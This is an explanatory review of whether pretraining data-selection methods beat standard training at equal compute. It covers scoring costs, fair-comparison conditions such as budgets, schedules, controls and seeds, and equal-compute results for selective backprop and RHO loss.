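# Does data selection beat standard training at equal compute? Evidence on the efficiency of pretraining data-selection methods

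## What is data selection for pretraining, and what is it supposed to save?

Data selection for pretraining means choosing which text a language model learns from, and in what proportions, instead of training it on a random draw from the corpus. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building such a model, in which it learns to predict text. Later, shorter stages teach it to follow instructions. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages, holds around 250 billion pages and grows by three to five billion a month. Developers cannot train on everything they could collect, so they need a rule for leaving text out. The simplest rule is a uniform random draw. Training on such a draw is standard training, the baseline that selection methods are meant to improve on.

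Randomly sampled data may already have been cleaned, though. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) notes that FineWeb, the web corpus used in many of the experiments, has gone through large-scale deduplication and quality filtering. A method that beats random sampling from FineWeb therefore improves on that earlier cleaning.

### What happens in a training run

A language model handles text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. Developers cut long documents into sequences of a fixed length and group the sequences into batches. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) used batches of 32 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, or 65,536 tokens per batch.

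One batch makes one training step. In the forward pass, the computer runs the batch through the model, which at each position gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how badly the model did. For a sequence of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. In the backward pass, the computer works back through the same calculation and finds, for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), how the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. The list of these changes is the gradient. An update rule, the optimizer, then shifts all the parameters a small way in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next step begins with a fresh batch. The largest model that Ferbach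 and colleagues trained has 2.6 billion parameters. At their rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that comes to about 52 billion tokens and some 800,000 steps.

Researchers mostly use two kinds of score to judge whether training worked. Held-out loss is the same loss measured on text they kept out of training. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3.4 corresponds to a typical probability of about 3% for the right token, and a loss of 2.8 to about 6%. Small differences in loss add up over a passage. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), lowering the loss by $\Delta L$ multiplies the probability of a text of $n$ tokens by $e^{n\Delta L}$, so a drop of 0.06 makes a 100-token passage about 400 times as probable.

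Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions in a fixed test that the model gets right. *DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026), for example, uses ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the plausible continuation of a short description. Accuracy is closer to what people want from a model, but it is coarser because it changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. The two scores can also conflict, particularly when the selection rule favours text that resembles the test.

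### Why a better token would be worth so much

Loss falls slowly as training grows. The usual description is a power law, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes as

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the compute (or the amount of data, or the model size), $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of $C$ gets below, and $\alpha$ is a small positive number. Small exponents make for bad bargains. Ferbach and colleagues fitted a slightly richer curve, with two power-law terms, to models of increasing size trained on FineWeb. At the compute of their largest run, the fitted loss for their baseline optimizer works out at about 2.52. Doubling the compute, with the model and the data growing together, brings it to about 2.45.

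The exponents are small, but their estimated size depends partly on how the curve is fitted. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that leaving out the loss floor $L_\infty$, as some earlier work did, cuts the estimated exponent nearly in half for one family of models. With either fit, the compute needed to lower the loss further rises quickly.

Developers have bought more compute to keep lowering the loss. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them is rising 3.5-fold a year. A method that reached the same loss with half the tokens would halve the training cost, or let the developer train a better model for the same money. Because the loss curve is flat, even a small reduction in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute. On the fitted curve above,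 a selection method that lowered the final loss by 0.06 or 0.07 would match the gain from doubling the training budget.

A model could learn more per token from selected text than from random text for several reasons. Web corpora contain near-copies, and a model learns little from a second copy. They also contain low-quality pages, and much of the text, even when it is good, has little to do with what the developer wants the model to do well. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Selection Pays for Itself*, treat these as separate gains, because removing copies, raising quality and matching a target discard different documents and require different amounts of compute.

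### The theoretical promise

The best-known argument that selection could do more than reduce the training needed by a constant factor comes from Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*. They start from how slowly loss falls under the power law. By their reading of earlier language-model results, going from a loss of 3.4 to 2.8 takes ten times as much training data. If an extra random example adds so little, they reason, most examples must be largely redundant and could be discarded. To make this exact, they analysed a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, that learns from examples labelled by another perceptron, the "teacher". An example is hard if it lies close to the teacher's decision boundary and easy if it lies far away. With random examples, the error falls in inverse proportion to their number. If only the hardest examples are kept, and the fraction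 kept shrinks as the initial pool grows, the error falls at least exponentially with the number kept. This is because each additional random example gives less and less new information about where the boundary lies, while each hard example still gives a finite amount.

The promised gain depends on three conditions. First, the pool must be large, because when data is scarce, keeping the easy examples works better than keeping the hard ones. Second, the fraction kept must go on shrinking, because at any fixed fraction the error returns to the ordinary power law. Third, the ranking must be good. In practice the teacher isn't available, so a rough "probe" model ranks the examples instead. If the probe's weights point 10 degrees away from the teacher's, then with abundant data there is no benefit to pruning below 24% of the pool, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. The curve also leaves out the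 work of scoring the pool. Its horizontal axis counts only the examples kept, and since the kept fraction has to shrink, the pool to be scored grows faster than the training set.

Sorscher and colleagues saw better than power-law scaling in experiments, but all of these used image classifiers, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Later theory has narrowed the claim. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, argue that pruning by score does worse than pruning at random when about 30% of the data or less is kept, which is where the exponential gains were supposed to be. They attribute this to the remaining examples no longer resembling the data as a whole, so that the model ends up solving a different problem, and they propose mixing some random examples back in. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*,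 compared keeping hard examples with keeping everything in four simulated regimes. Pruning did better in only one, where data was abundant and the source of the training labels was accurate. They also tested their predictions on ImageNet. These results leave open what happens with web text, because hard examples in a curated image collection are often informative, while a web passage that is hard to predict may simply be garbled.

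### The kinds of selection

All the methods have two parts, which Albalak and colleagues call a utility function and a selection mechanism. The utility function gives each piece of text a utility score, a number that estimates how much training on that text would help. The text being scored is called the candidate pool. The selection mechanism uses the scores to decide what to train on, for instance by keeping everything above a threshold or by sampling high-scoring text more often.

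Selection methods differ in when they select data. Static selection, or filtering, happens once, before training starts, so it does not account for what the model learns during training. Online selection repeats the choice during training based on the model's current state, on the theory that a document useful at step 1,000 may no longer be useful by step 500,000. Methods also differ in what they select, from single tokens to the share of training data drawn from each source.

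The most familiar unit of selection is the whole document. In static selection, a developer might run a classifier over the corpus to estimate how likely each page is to be a Wikipedia article, then keep the pages with a probability above 0.9. DAiSy instead selects documents online. At each training step, a small linear model predicts the utility of each document in a window of candidates, and the language model trains on the highest-ranked ones.

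Other methods select examples or sequences, which may be only parts of documents. *When Less is More* (2023) pruned language-model pretraining data using perplexity and two scores that Sorscher and colleagues had benchmarked on images, EL2N and memorization. Pruning by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, means running an existing model over the corpus and dropping part of the text according to how well the model predicts it. OPUS selects data during training. At every step, it draws a buffer of candidate sequences, scores them against the current model, and trains on only a fraction of them.

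Selecting individual tokens before training is routine, since stripping the HTML tags from a web page is a form of it. Selecting them during training is rarer. In *Rho-1* (2024), the model still processes the full sequence, but only the tokens that suit the current stage of pretraining count towards the loss.

The last group sets the proportions of sources, such as web pages, books and code, rather than choosing individual documents. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, call this data mixing and note that developers often combine it with document selection. RegMix, a static example, trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a regression that predicts the loss from the mixture, and trains the large model on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *RegMix-D*, extend this to proportions that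 change during training. One version changes the mixture during training but follows a schedule chosen entirely beforehand. The other adjusts the mixture in response to the loss observed during training.

### Where the saving can disappear

Scoring text takes compute too. Suppose standard training reaches a certain score after 100 billion tokens, using 100 units of compute. A selection method reaches the same score with 50 billion tokens, so its training uses 50 units. But to find those tokens, it has to score 100 billion candidates. If scoring a token takes half as much compute as training on it, scoring uses another 50 units. The method then uses 100 units in total, the same as standard training.

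Scoring can easily take more compute than selection saves. A score that depends on the gradient needs, in its plain form, a forward and a backward pass on every candidate, which is as much work as training on it. Fan and Jaggi describe earlier online methods that draw twice as many candidates as they keep and score them all this way. In the example, scoring would then take 100 units and the whole procedure 150, which is 50% more than standard training, even though the model still trains on half as many tokens. Much of the work in the field has gone into avoiding this scoring compute.

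Luo and colleagues frame the same problem as a choice under a fixed compute budget. A developer has 100 units of compute. The selected data gives a better model than random data when both get 100 units of training, but selecting it uses 20, which leaves only 80 for training. Whether the selected data still wins depends on how much the missing 20 units would have lowered the loss. On Ferbach and colleagues' fitted curve, again at the compute of their largest run, cutting compute by a fifth raises the loss by roughly 0.02, so a selector that led by 0.05 at equal training would stay ahead, while one that led by 0.01 would fall behind.

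Two questions therefore need separate answers, though papers on data selection often combine them. The first is whether the selected data is better when every method trains on the same amount. The second is whether the whole procedure is worth running when the compute used for selection counts toward the same budget as training. The method that trained on 50 billion tokens and used 50 units on scoring selected better data, but the whole procedure was not worth running.

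## What does "equal compute" mean, and how is the cost of selection counted?

An equal-compute comparison shows whether a selection procedure is worth running, because it counts selection and training toward the same compute total. Many papers instead run a matched-token comparison, which leaves out the compute used for scoring. Equal compute is hard to arrange because the experimenter has to choose a unit, and a selector that adds almost no compute when measured in one unit can add a lot when measured in another.

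### Fixing the budget

The number of training steps is the easiest thing to hold equal, but it is a poor choice for data selection because it ignores any extra time each step takes. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) tested six techniques proposed to speed up training, two of which select data. They criticize work in this area for often plotting progress against steps even when the new method's steps take longer. RHO loss, one of the two selection methods, ranks candidate examples by how much worse the current model predicts them than a reference model trained on held-out text. When RHO loss picked each batch from a pool ten times the batch size, training took about 5.3 times as long as standard training for the same number of steps.

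Counting FLOPs removes this problem. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, so the count measures light and heavy computations in the same unit, and it doesn't depend on the machine. But Kaddour and colleagues point out that FLOP counts ignore memory access and communication, which also take time, and how much of the work the hardware can do in parallel.

Fan and Jaggi provide an extreme example of selection that takes few FLOPs but slows training. One of their baselines compares a document's embedding, a list of 768 numbers that a small model computed in advance, with the average embedding of a target set (a small collection of text representing what the model should become good at). This comparison takes under two thousand FLOPs per document, while training their 124M-parameter model takes 855 million FLOPs per token. Yet when the selector considered 64 candidates for every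 document it kept, each training step took 51% longer because the machine had to read so many more embeddings. On their 720M-parameter model, whose steps last four times as long, the delay was 9%.

Wall-clock time, the actual duration of a run, includes such delays, but it also depends on many factors unrelated to the method. Kaddour and colleagues mention hidden background processes and the processor's clock rate, and add that researchers on shared clusters often can't choose their hardware. Comparing times measured on different laboratories' machines is therefore not very informative.

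*No Train No Gain* measures compute in reference system time. The experimenter picks one reference machine, measures the average time per step on it over 1,000 steps, and multiplies by the number of steps in the real run. If a step takes 0.2 seconds on the reference machine, a run of 200,000 steps counts as 11.1 hours, whether the cluster that ran it took five hours or thirty. For its experiments with BERT, an older kind of language model that learns to fill in missing words, the paper used a single NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card with fixed software versions as the reference.

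Reference system time still depends on the quirks of the reference machine. An average step time also misses anything that happens between steps, which matters for selectors that stop to rescore the data. MATES, a selector that Fan and Jaggi tested, periodically retrains a small model to predict which documents will help. Its ordinary steps took 0.1004 seconds, against 0.1012 for standard training, so by step time alone it would appear to add no overhead. Over the whole run, it used 66.5 GPU-hours, against 28.8 for standard training, where a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.

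Measuring compute in time or arithmetic operations also leaves out memory. Fan and Jaggi's version of OPUS, which scores candidates by their gradients, needed 51.6 GiB per processor when it chose whole documents, compared with 16.2 GiB for standard training. A developer whose processors lack that much memory would have to shrink the batch or buy other hardware, no matter how many hours were budgeted.

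### Reading each method at the end of its own run

Even with a good unit of compute, an experimenter can spoil the comparison by evaluating the models at the wrong point in training. The learning rate sets how far each update moves a model's parameters. Developers usually raise it to a peak early on and then lower it towards zero, following a learning-rate schedule. A model tends to reach its best loss only at the end of the schedule, because until then the updates are large enough to keep the parameters from settling into a good solution.

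Suppose a standard run has a schedule planned for 20 hours. Under the common cosine schedule, the learning rate after a fraction $f$ of the run is

$$\eta(f) = \eta_{\max}\,\frac{1+\cos(\pi f)}{2},$$

so after 10 hours it is still at half its peak. A selection method, meanwhile, has a schedule that ends at 10 hours. If the experimenter compares the two models at the 10-hour mark, the selection method has finished and the baseline hasn't. The baseline will look worse than a standard run planned to end at 10 hours would have looked. The "selection method" would show a lead here even if it picked its data at random.

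Experimenters sometimes train two methods for the same number of steps, find that they perform about equally well, and claim a speed-up for the one that finished sooner. But the slower method might have done just as well in the shorter time with a shorter learning-rate schedule. Kaddour and colleagues found this pitfall in several of the papers whose techniques they tested, including the one that introduced selective backprop, which trains mostly on high-loss examples. They require the learning-rate schedule to use the same unit as the budget. With a budget of 12 hours of reference system time, the learning rate must depend on elapsed reference time and reach its final value at hour 12.

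One long run therefore can't supply results for several budgets, and a plot of its loss against GPU-hours gives a fair comparison only at the final point. Kaddour and colleagues trained separate models for 6, 12 and 24 hours.

The error can also work against selection. Fan and Jaggi planned every run for 33.6 billion tokens, or 256,000 steps of the 124M model, and standard training finished in 28.8 GPU-hours with a loss of 3.519 on held-out benchmark text. To compare at equal compute, they took the losses of the slower selection methods at 28.8 GPU-hours. OPUS had a loss of 3.625 after about 39,000 steps, 15% of its schedule, when the cosine formula puts the learning rate at 94% of its peak. MATES had a loss of 3.573 a little over a third of the way through. Fan and Jaggi conclude that both methods fall behind standard training at equal compute. They may be right, but they compare a finished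 model with two unfinished ones. A proper test would give OPUS a schedule that ends after 39,000 steps.

### The cost ledger

The compute needed for scoring can be estimated from the structure of training. In a forward pass, each parameter of a layer is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass does two calculations of that size, one to carry the error signal to the layer below and one to compute the gradient for the layer's own parameters. A backward pass therefore takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, and training on a token takes about three times as much as a forward pass alone. Fan and Jaggi count 285 million FLOPs per token for a forward pass of their 124M model and 855 million for a training step.

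*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) uses the same convention to count the compute needed for four kinds of score. The paper studies fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, but the same arithmetic applies to pretraining. Training Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, once over the paper's pool of about 100 million tokens takes roughly $4.7 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs. Ranking the same pool with BM25, a search-engine formula that compares word frequencies, takes about $10^8$ FLOPs, which is negligible. Embedding the pool with a 220-million-parameter model takes $4.4 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs, about 1% of the training compute. Measuring the loss of every example with the 7B model itself takes one forward pass per token, or a third of the training compute.

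In theory, gradient scoring takes as much compute as training, but in practice it can take more. Yin and Rush estimated that LESS, the gradient method they tested, used $8.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, nearly 1.8 times the compute needed to train on the whole pool. LESS begins with a short warm-up run, and they estimated the compute for its gradient stage from running times, which were 48 hours for that stage and 6 hours for the warm-up.

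Two quantities turn these prices into a total. The relative scoring cost, $s$, is the compute to score one token divided by the compute to train on one token. The oversampling factor, $\lambda$, is the number of candidate tokens scored for each token trained on. For every token it trains on, a selection method then spends

$$1 + \lambda s$$

times what standard training spends. With $\lambda = 10$ and a scorer as large as the model in training, $s$ is one third, so each trained token costs $1 + 10/3$, or 4.3 times the standard price. With a scorer one tenth the size, $s$ falls to one thirtieth and the price to 1.3.

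| Score | $s$ | Cost per trained token at $\lambda = 2$ | Cost per trained token at $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word statistics | about 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Embedding from a small encoder | 0.01 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Loss under a model one tenth the size | 0.033 | 1.07 | 1.33 |
| Loss under a same-size model | 0.33 | 1.67 | 4.33 |
| Gradient of a same-size model | 1 | 3.00 | 11.00 |

The formula overstates the compute when training can reuse part of the scoring work. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) describes a training step that runs a forward and backward pass on every candidate, scores the resulting gradients, and builds the update from the gradients of the candidates it keeps. The kept candidates need no second pass, so the compute per trained token is $\lambda$ instead of $1 + \lambda$, or 2 instead of 3 at $\lambda = 2$. With gradient scores, the method that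 trained on 50 billion tokens and scored 100 billion would then use 100 units of compute instead of 150, but it would still only tie with standard training. A method that scores by loss can save at most the forward pass on the examples it keeps, which is a third of the compute needed to train on them.

DAiSy, Fan and Jaggi's own method, takes reuse further by training its linear selector on exact utility scores, which come from the normal backward pass on the documents the model has just trained on. Computing these scores adds 5.0% to the FLOPs of training, and refreshing the gradient of the target set adds 0.6%. Scoring a candidate takes so little compute that $\lambda$ barely affects the FLOP count, but it does affect running time because the machine has to read the embeddings. With between 2 and 64 candidates per kept document, steps took 13% to 51% longer on the 124M model. On the 720M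 model, they took 6% longer with 4 candidates and 12% longer with 64.

The ledger's estimate is close to the measured time for selective backprop but about a fifth too low for RHO loss. Kaddour and colleagues' version of selective backprop keeps an example with probability equal to its loss percentile, so it keeps half on average and $\lambda = 2$. With $s$ at one third, the ledger gives 1.67, and they measured about 1.7. For RHO loss with ten candidates per example, the ledger gives 4.3, and they measured 5.3.

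The spread is far wider for gradient scores. Wang and colleagues report that a direct implementation of selection at every step slows training more than 3.5-fold, a little above the 3.0 that the ledger gives for gradient scores at $\lambda = 2$. Their method, OPUS, reduces the overhead to 4.7%. It compresses the gradients into short summaries and compares them using a technique called ghost gradients, which computes products between gradients during an ordinary backward pass without storing each gradient. Fan and Jaggi also implemented OPUS, scoring only the first 512 tokens of each candidate. In their implementation, a step took 4.35 times as long as a standard one when OPUS chose fixed-length sequences, and 7.27 times as long when it chose documents. The same method therefore takes 1.05 or 4.35 times as long as standard training depending on the implementation, and that difference alone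 could change the verdict at equal compute.

### From fewer tokens to less compute

The token multiplier, $M$, measures how much better the selected text is. It is the number of tokens that standard training needs to reach a given score, divided by the number that the selection method trains on to reach it. If standard training needs $N$ tokens, the selection method needs $N/M$, each at a price of $1 + \lambda s$. The ratio of the two totals is the net compute multiplier:

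$$\frac{N}{(N/M)(1+\lambda s)} = \frac{M}{1+\lambda s}.$$

A selection method saves compute only if $M$ is larger than $1 + \lambda s$. With ten candidates per trained token and a same-size scorer, a selected token has to be worth more than 4.3 random tokens on average. With a scorer one tenth the size, the threshold falls to 1.33. The small scorer may select somewhat worse text, but the text would have to be much worse to cancel the compute savings.

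In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) give one of the few complete accounts of compute, including selection. They continued the pretraining of a 1.1-billion-parameter model on medical text and selected documents by how their gradients would affect what the model already knew. With one billion selected tokens, the model did better than one trained without selection on ten billion tokens, 30% of them general text mixed in to prevent forgetting. That gives $M = 10$ or a little more. In their setup, training on a billion tokens takes about 27 GPU-hours and the whole pipeline took 69, so selection used about 1.6 times as many GPU-hours as training. The net multiplier is therefore $10/2.6$, or 3.9, in GPU-hours. Counted in FLOPs, it is 5.7. The two differ mainly because the stages that compute gradients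 one document at a time use the hardware inefficiently, and one of them performed less than a quarter as many FLOPs per GPU-hour as training did.

The share of compute that goes to selection also depends on the size of the run. Selection used about 0.7 times as much compute as training at four billion selected tokens, compared with 1.6 times at one billion. Some of the work, such as the warm-up and measuring what the model has already learned, doesn't shrink with the number of tokens selected. A selector can therefore require too much compute for a small run even if its overhead would be negligible in a larger one.

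$M$ also depends on the score at which the experimenter compares the two runs. The loss curve flattens as training goes on, so the same lead in loss gives a much larger $M$ late in a run than early on.

### Spending a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed budget cares less about how much compute a selector saves than about how good the final model is. Luo and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem. Let $A$ be the selection procedure, $S$ the text it picks, $h$ the training schedule, and $\theta(S,h)$ the model that results. Then the developer wants

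$$\max_{A,\,S,\,h}\; P\big(\theta(S,h),\,T\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_{\text{selection}}(A) + C_{\text{training}}(S,h) + C_{\text{maintenance}} \le B,$$

where $P$ is performance on the target $T$, $B$ is the total budget, and maintenance covers the cost of keeping scores up to date. Compute that serves both selection and training counts once.

In their example, selection uses 20 units of a 100-unit compute budget. This raises the total compute per trained token by 25%, so selection beats standard training only if $M$ exceeds 1.25.

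Luo and colleagues separate the question of whether selection beats standard training at equal compute from an easier one often mistaken for it, which is whether selection uses less compute than training on the whole pool. Suppose training on the whole pool takes 100 units of compute, and a selector uses 50 units to score the pool and 20 to train on the best fifth. The total is 70, but training on a random fifth would take only 20, so using less compute than the full run doesn't show that selection worked. To test that, standard training should get the same 70 units, and the two models should be compared. In pretraining, the full run usually isn't even an option, because the pool holds more text than anyone can train on. The 3.9-fold saving on medical text is also measured against a larger run, so it doesn't show what standard training would achieve with the same 69 GPU-hours.

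The compute budget can affect which text a developer should select, as well as how much. A developer with little compute may do best to train on a small set of the best pages, but one with ten times as much would run out of those pages and have to repeat them or accept weaker text. Counting the selector's compute when evaluating a subset chosen in advance shows whether that subset was worth selecting, but a different subset might have suited the budget better.

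### Who pays for scores that many runs share

Some scores can serve more than one training run. If $K$ runs use the same scores, each run accounts for only $1/K$ of the scoring compute, and its total compute per trained token falls to $1 + \lambda s/K$. With loss scores from a same-size model at $\lambda = 10$, this total is 4.3 for a single run and 1.33 when ten runs share the scores. This amortisation can make a compute-heavy selector look reasonable.

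Whether several runs can legitimately share the compute spent on scoring depends on what the scores measure. Luo and colleagues list the changes that require recalculation in each case. An embedding depends only on the text, so developers can reuse it across models and targets until the pool changes. They can also reuse a quality score across models, but must recalculate it if they change their definition of quality. A gradient depends on the model, the target and the stage of training, although a smaller model's gradients sometimes select well for a larger one. Online selection computes scores from the model's current state, so they go out of date during the run and every run has to compute its own.

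Kaddour and colleagues applied amortisation in a way that favoured the methods they tested. RHO loss needs a reference model and a pass of that model over the whole training set. They left both out of the compute budget, reasoning that many runs could share them, and counted only the forward passes that the method makes during training. The reference model alone took 6 to 12 hours to train, depending on the dataset, against total budgets of 6 to 24 hours, so a developer training a single model would have used a large part of the budget, or all of it, before the real run began. Even so, neither selection method beat standard training.

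Compute shared across runs is easy to overlook when the scoring happens before the experiment starts. Fan and Jaggi calculate DAiSy's GPU-hours as the time per step multiplied by the number of steps, which leaves out embedding the corpus. The encoder, XLM-RoBERTa-base, has as many layers as their 124M model and the same width. By the FLOP convention above, embedding a token therefore takes roughly a fifth of the compute needed to train the 124M model on it. With four candidates for every document kept, the compute for a single run would nearly double if it included embedding every candidate in full. With 64 candidates, embedding would take over ten times as much compute as training. The added compute would be smaller relative to training for a larger model, and almost zero for a laboratory that had already embedded its corpus for other reasons.

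Public releases raise the same issue on a larger scale. Someone who downloads a scored corpus may need almost no extra compute to apply the scores, while the organisation that released it bore all the compute of producing them. Luo and colleagues treat using the scores and building them as separate decisions. The downloader needs to know whether the scores improve the next run, but the case for building them depends on the total gain across every run that will use them, which requires a forecast of the number of runs. Yin and Rush, for example, found that for a 7B model, the compute spent on gradient scores had to be shared across 10 to 20 tasks before the scores were worthwhile.

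### The conditions of a fair test

A fair test gives every method the same total compute budget, in a stated unit, and a learning-rate schedule that decays fully by the time the budget runs out. Each method must also use its whole budget. If an experimenter fixes both the total compute and the number of training tokens, the method that needs less compute will have some left over. Luo and colleagues want the experimenter to state how the leftover compute is used, since training on new text, repeating old text and training longer on the selected text aren't equivalent. They also require that the final test questions not be used for training, scoring or tuning.

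The baseline should be set up as carefully as the new method. Kaddour and colleagues took their BERT settings from a recipe that Geiping and Goldstein had designed for training on one graphics card in a day, so standard training was already adapted to the size of the budget. A baseline model can also be too small for its budget. Fan and Jaggi trained their 124M model on about 15 times as many tokens as is usually recommended for its size. At that point extra random text does little for so small a model, and the same compute could have trained a larger one. A selector that beats this baseline hasn't necessarily beaten the best use of the budget.

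The test also needs a random-selection control, a run that trains on as much text as the selector keeps but picks it at random. Without it, the experimenter can't tell whether the choice of text mattered or only the amount. In a fine-tuning experiment, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) scored 62,562 reasoning examples for how well structured the reasoning was and kept the top 15,607. Training on those gave a mean accuracy of 69.5%, the same as training on the full set, while training on 15,607 random examples gave 69.0%. Selection beat random choice by half a point, compared with a predicted margin of more than two, so nearly all of the fourfold saving came from using fewer examples.

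Half a point is also well within the noise, so a fair test repeats each run with several random seeds, which fix random choices such as the model's starting parameters. Kaddour and colleagues used three seeds and found that, after 24 hours of training, the baseline's score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. A selector that leads by one point in a single run on such a benchmark may be no better than the baseline.

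Finally, the compute budget should include tuning. A selector adds settings to those of standard training, such as how many candidates to score and how strongly to favour the high scorers. Kaddour and colleagues tried three levels of selectivity for selective backprop and four candidate-pool sizes for RHO loss, but their budgets cover only the final runs. Counting the trials would have made the selection methods look worse. A developer can reduce the compute spent on tuning by doing it on a small model before a large run, provided that the best setting carries over.

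## Does training only on high-loss examples or tokens beat standard training?

The simplest online selection methods train only on text with a high loss, because a model learns little from text it already predicts well. They score text with a forward pass, which takes a third of the compute of training on it, and run the backward pass only on the text they select. Kaddour and colleagues tested two such methods at equal compute, in what is still one of the strictest tests of online selection in language-model pretraining.

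### Selective backprop

Jiang, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers*, introduced selective backprop. It goes through the training data in random order and handles each example as follows:

1. Run a forward pass and record the loss.
2. Find the percentile of that loss among the losses of recently seen examples.
3. Keep the example with probability $p = (\text{percentile})^{\beta}$.
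4. Once the kept examples fill a batch, run the usual forward and backward pass on them and update the model.

The exponent $\beta$ sets how strongly the method favours hard examples. On average, the method keeps a fraction $1/(1+\beta)$ of the examples it scores, which is half at $\beta = 1$ and a third at $\beta = 2$.

Jiang and colleagues use an example's loss to approximate the size of its gradient, because low-loss examples barely change the parameters. In one of their image models, the gradient from only the 10% of examples with the highest losses matched the sign of the full-data gradient in over 80% of its entries.

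The selective backprop experiments all used image classifiers. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the method cut the number of backward passes by about 70% and halved the time to reach an error of 1.72%. Across SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it reached target error rates up to 3.5 times faster than standard training. Over half of the remaining time went on forward passes, so a variant rescored examples only every third epoch (an epoch is one pass through the dataset) and reused old losses in between, which saved another 26%. A language model usually sees each document at most once in pretraining, so there are no old losses to reuse.

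### RHO loss

An example can have a high loss because the model hasn't learned it yet or because it can't be learned, like a string of random characters. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) gave 10% of the images in CIFAR-100 a random label and trained on the examples with the highest loss. Final accuracy was 4%, compared with 50% for standard training.

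Their alternative, RHO loss (short for reducible holdout loss), scores an example $x$ by

$$\text{score}(x) = L_{\text{current}}(x) - L_{\text{holdout}}(x),$$

where $L_{\text{current}}$ is the loss of the model in training and $L_{\text{holdout}}$ is the loss of a second model that has trained only on data held back from the main run. If the current model already knows the example, both losses are low and so is the score. If the example is noise, both losses are high and they cancel. The score is high only when the holdout model can predict the example and the current model can't yet, which suggests that there is something in it to learn.

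The formula comes from the goal of picking the example that would most reduce the loss on the holdout data if the model trained on it. Testing every candidate this way would take far too much compute. But by Bayes' rule, training on an example reduces the holdout loss by as much as training on the holdout data would reduce the example's loss. So the ideal score is the example's current loss minus its loss under a model that has trained on the holdout data as well as on everything so far. Mindermann and colleagues simplified this by using a small second model, trained only on the holdout data and never updated. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the simplified score and a close approximation of the ideal score was 0.51.

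At each step, RHO loss draws ten times as many examples as it needs, computes their losses, subtracts the stored holdout losses and trains on the top tenth. Its main result is on Clothing-1M, a million photographs of clothes from the web, many of them mislabelled. Averaged over several architectures, it reached the best accuracy of standard training in 18 times fewer steps, and its final accuracy was about two points higher. But including the scoring and the holdout model, it used only 2.7 times fewer FLOPs. That is still a clear win, but the task is unlike language pretraining because it has only 14 possible answers and involves many passes over mislabelled data. The only text experiments were two small classification tasks, on grammar and sentiment, with an already pretrained language model.

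### The equal-compute test

Kaddour and colleagues pretrained a 16-layer BERT with 120 million parameters on a single graphics card. They trained for 6, 12 and 24 hours of reference system time on C4, a corpus of web pages. They also did 12-hour runs on BookCorpus and Wikipedia, which contain polished prose, and on MiniPile, which mixes web pages and books with code and scientific articles. Each learning-rate schedule was set to end when the training time ran out. They then fine-tuned the models on the language-understanding tasks in GLUE and the harder SuperGLUE, and averaged the scores over three seeds.

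The mildest selection tested in tuning worked best for both selective backprop and RHO loss. This was $\beta = 1$ for selective backprop and a candidate pool only twice the batch size for RHO loss. Stronger selection gave a worse held-out loss, at least partly because it leaves time for fewer updates.

Neither method beat standard training on any of the three corpora. After 24 hours on C4, the held-out loss was 2.10 for standard training, 2.18 for selective backprop and 2.16 for RHO loss, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02. The benchmark scores were closer:

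| Benchmark and budget | Standard training | Selective backprop | RHO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, 6 hours | 77.1 ± 0.2 | 75.3 ± 0.6 | 75.7 ± 0.1 |
| GLUE, 12 hours | 77.8 ± 0.2 | 76.6 ± 0.4 | 76.5 ± 1.3 |
| GLUE, 24 hours | 78.3 ± 1.1 | 77.9 ± 0.3 | 77.8 ± 0.2 |
| SuperGLUE, 6 hours | 57.8 ± 0.9 | 57.4 ± 0.4 | 57.6 ± 1.1 |
| SuperGLUE, 12 hours | 58.5 ± 1.1 | 59.1 ± 0.9 | 57.8 ± 0.6 |
| SuperGLUE, 24 hours | 58.6 ± 1.2 | 58.5 ± 0.4 | 58.7 ± 0.7 |

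On GLUE, both methods score below standard training at 6 and 12 hours, but by 24 hours the gap is within the noise. On SuperGLUE, there is no clear difference among the three.

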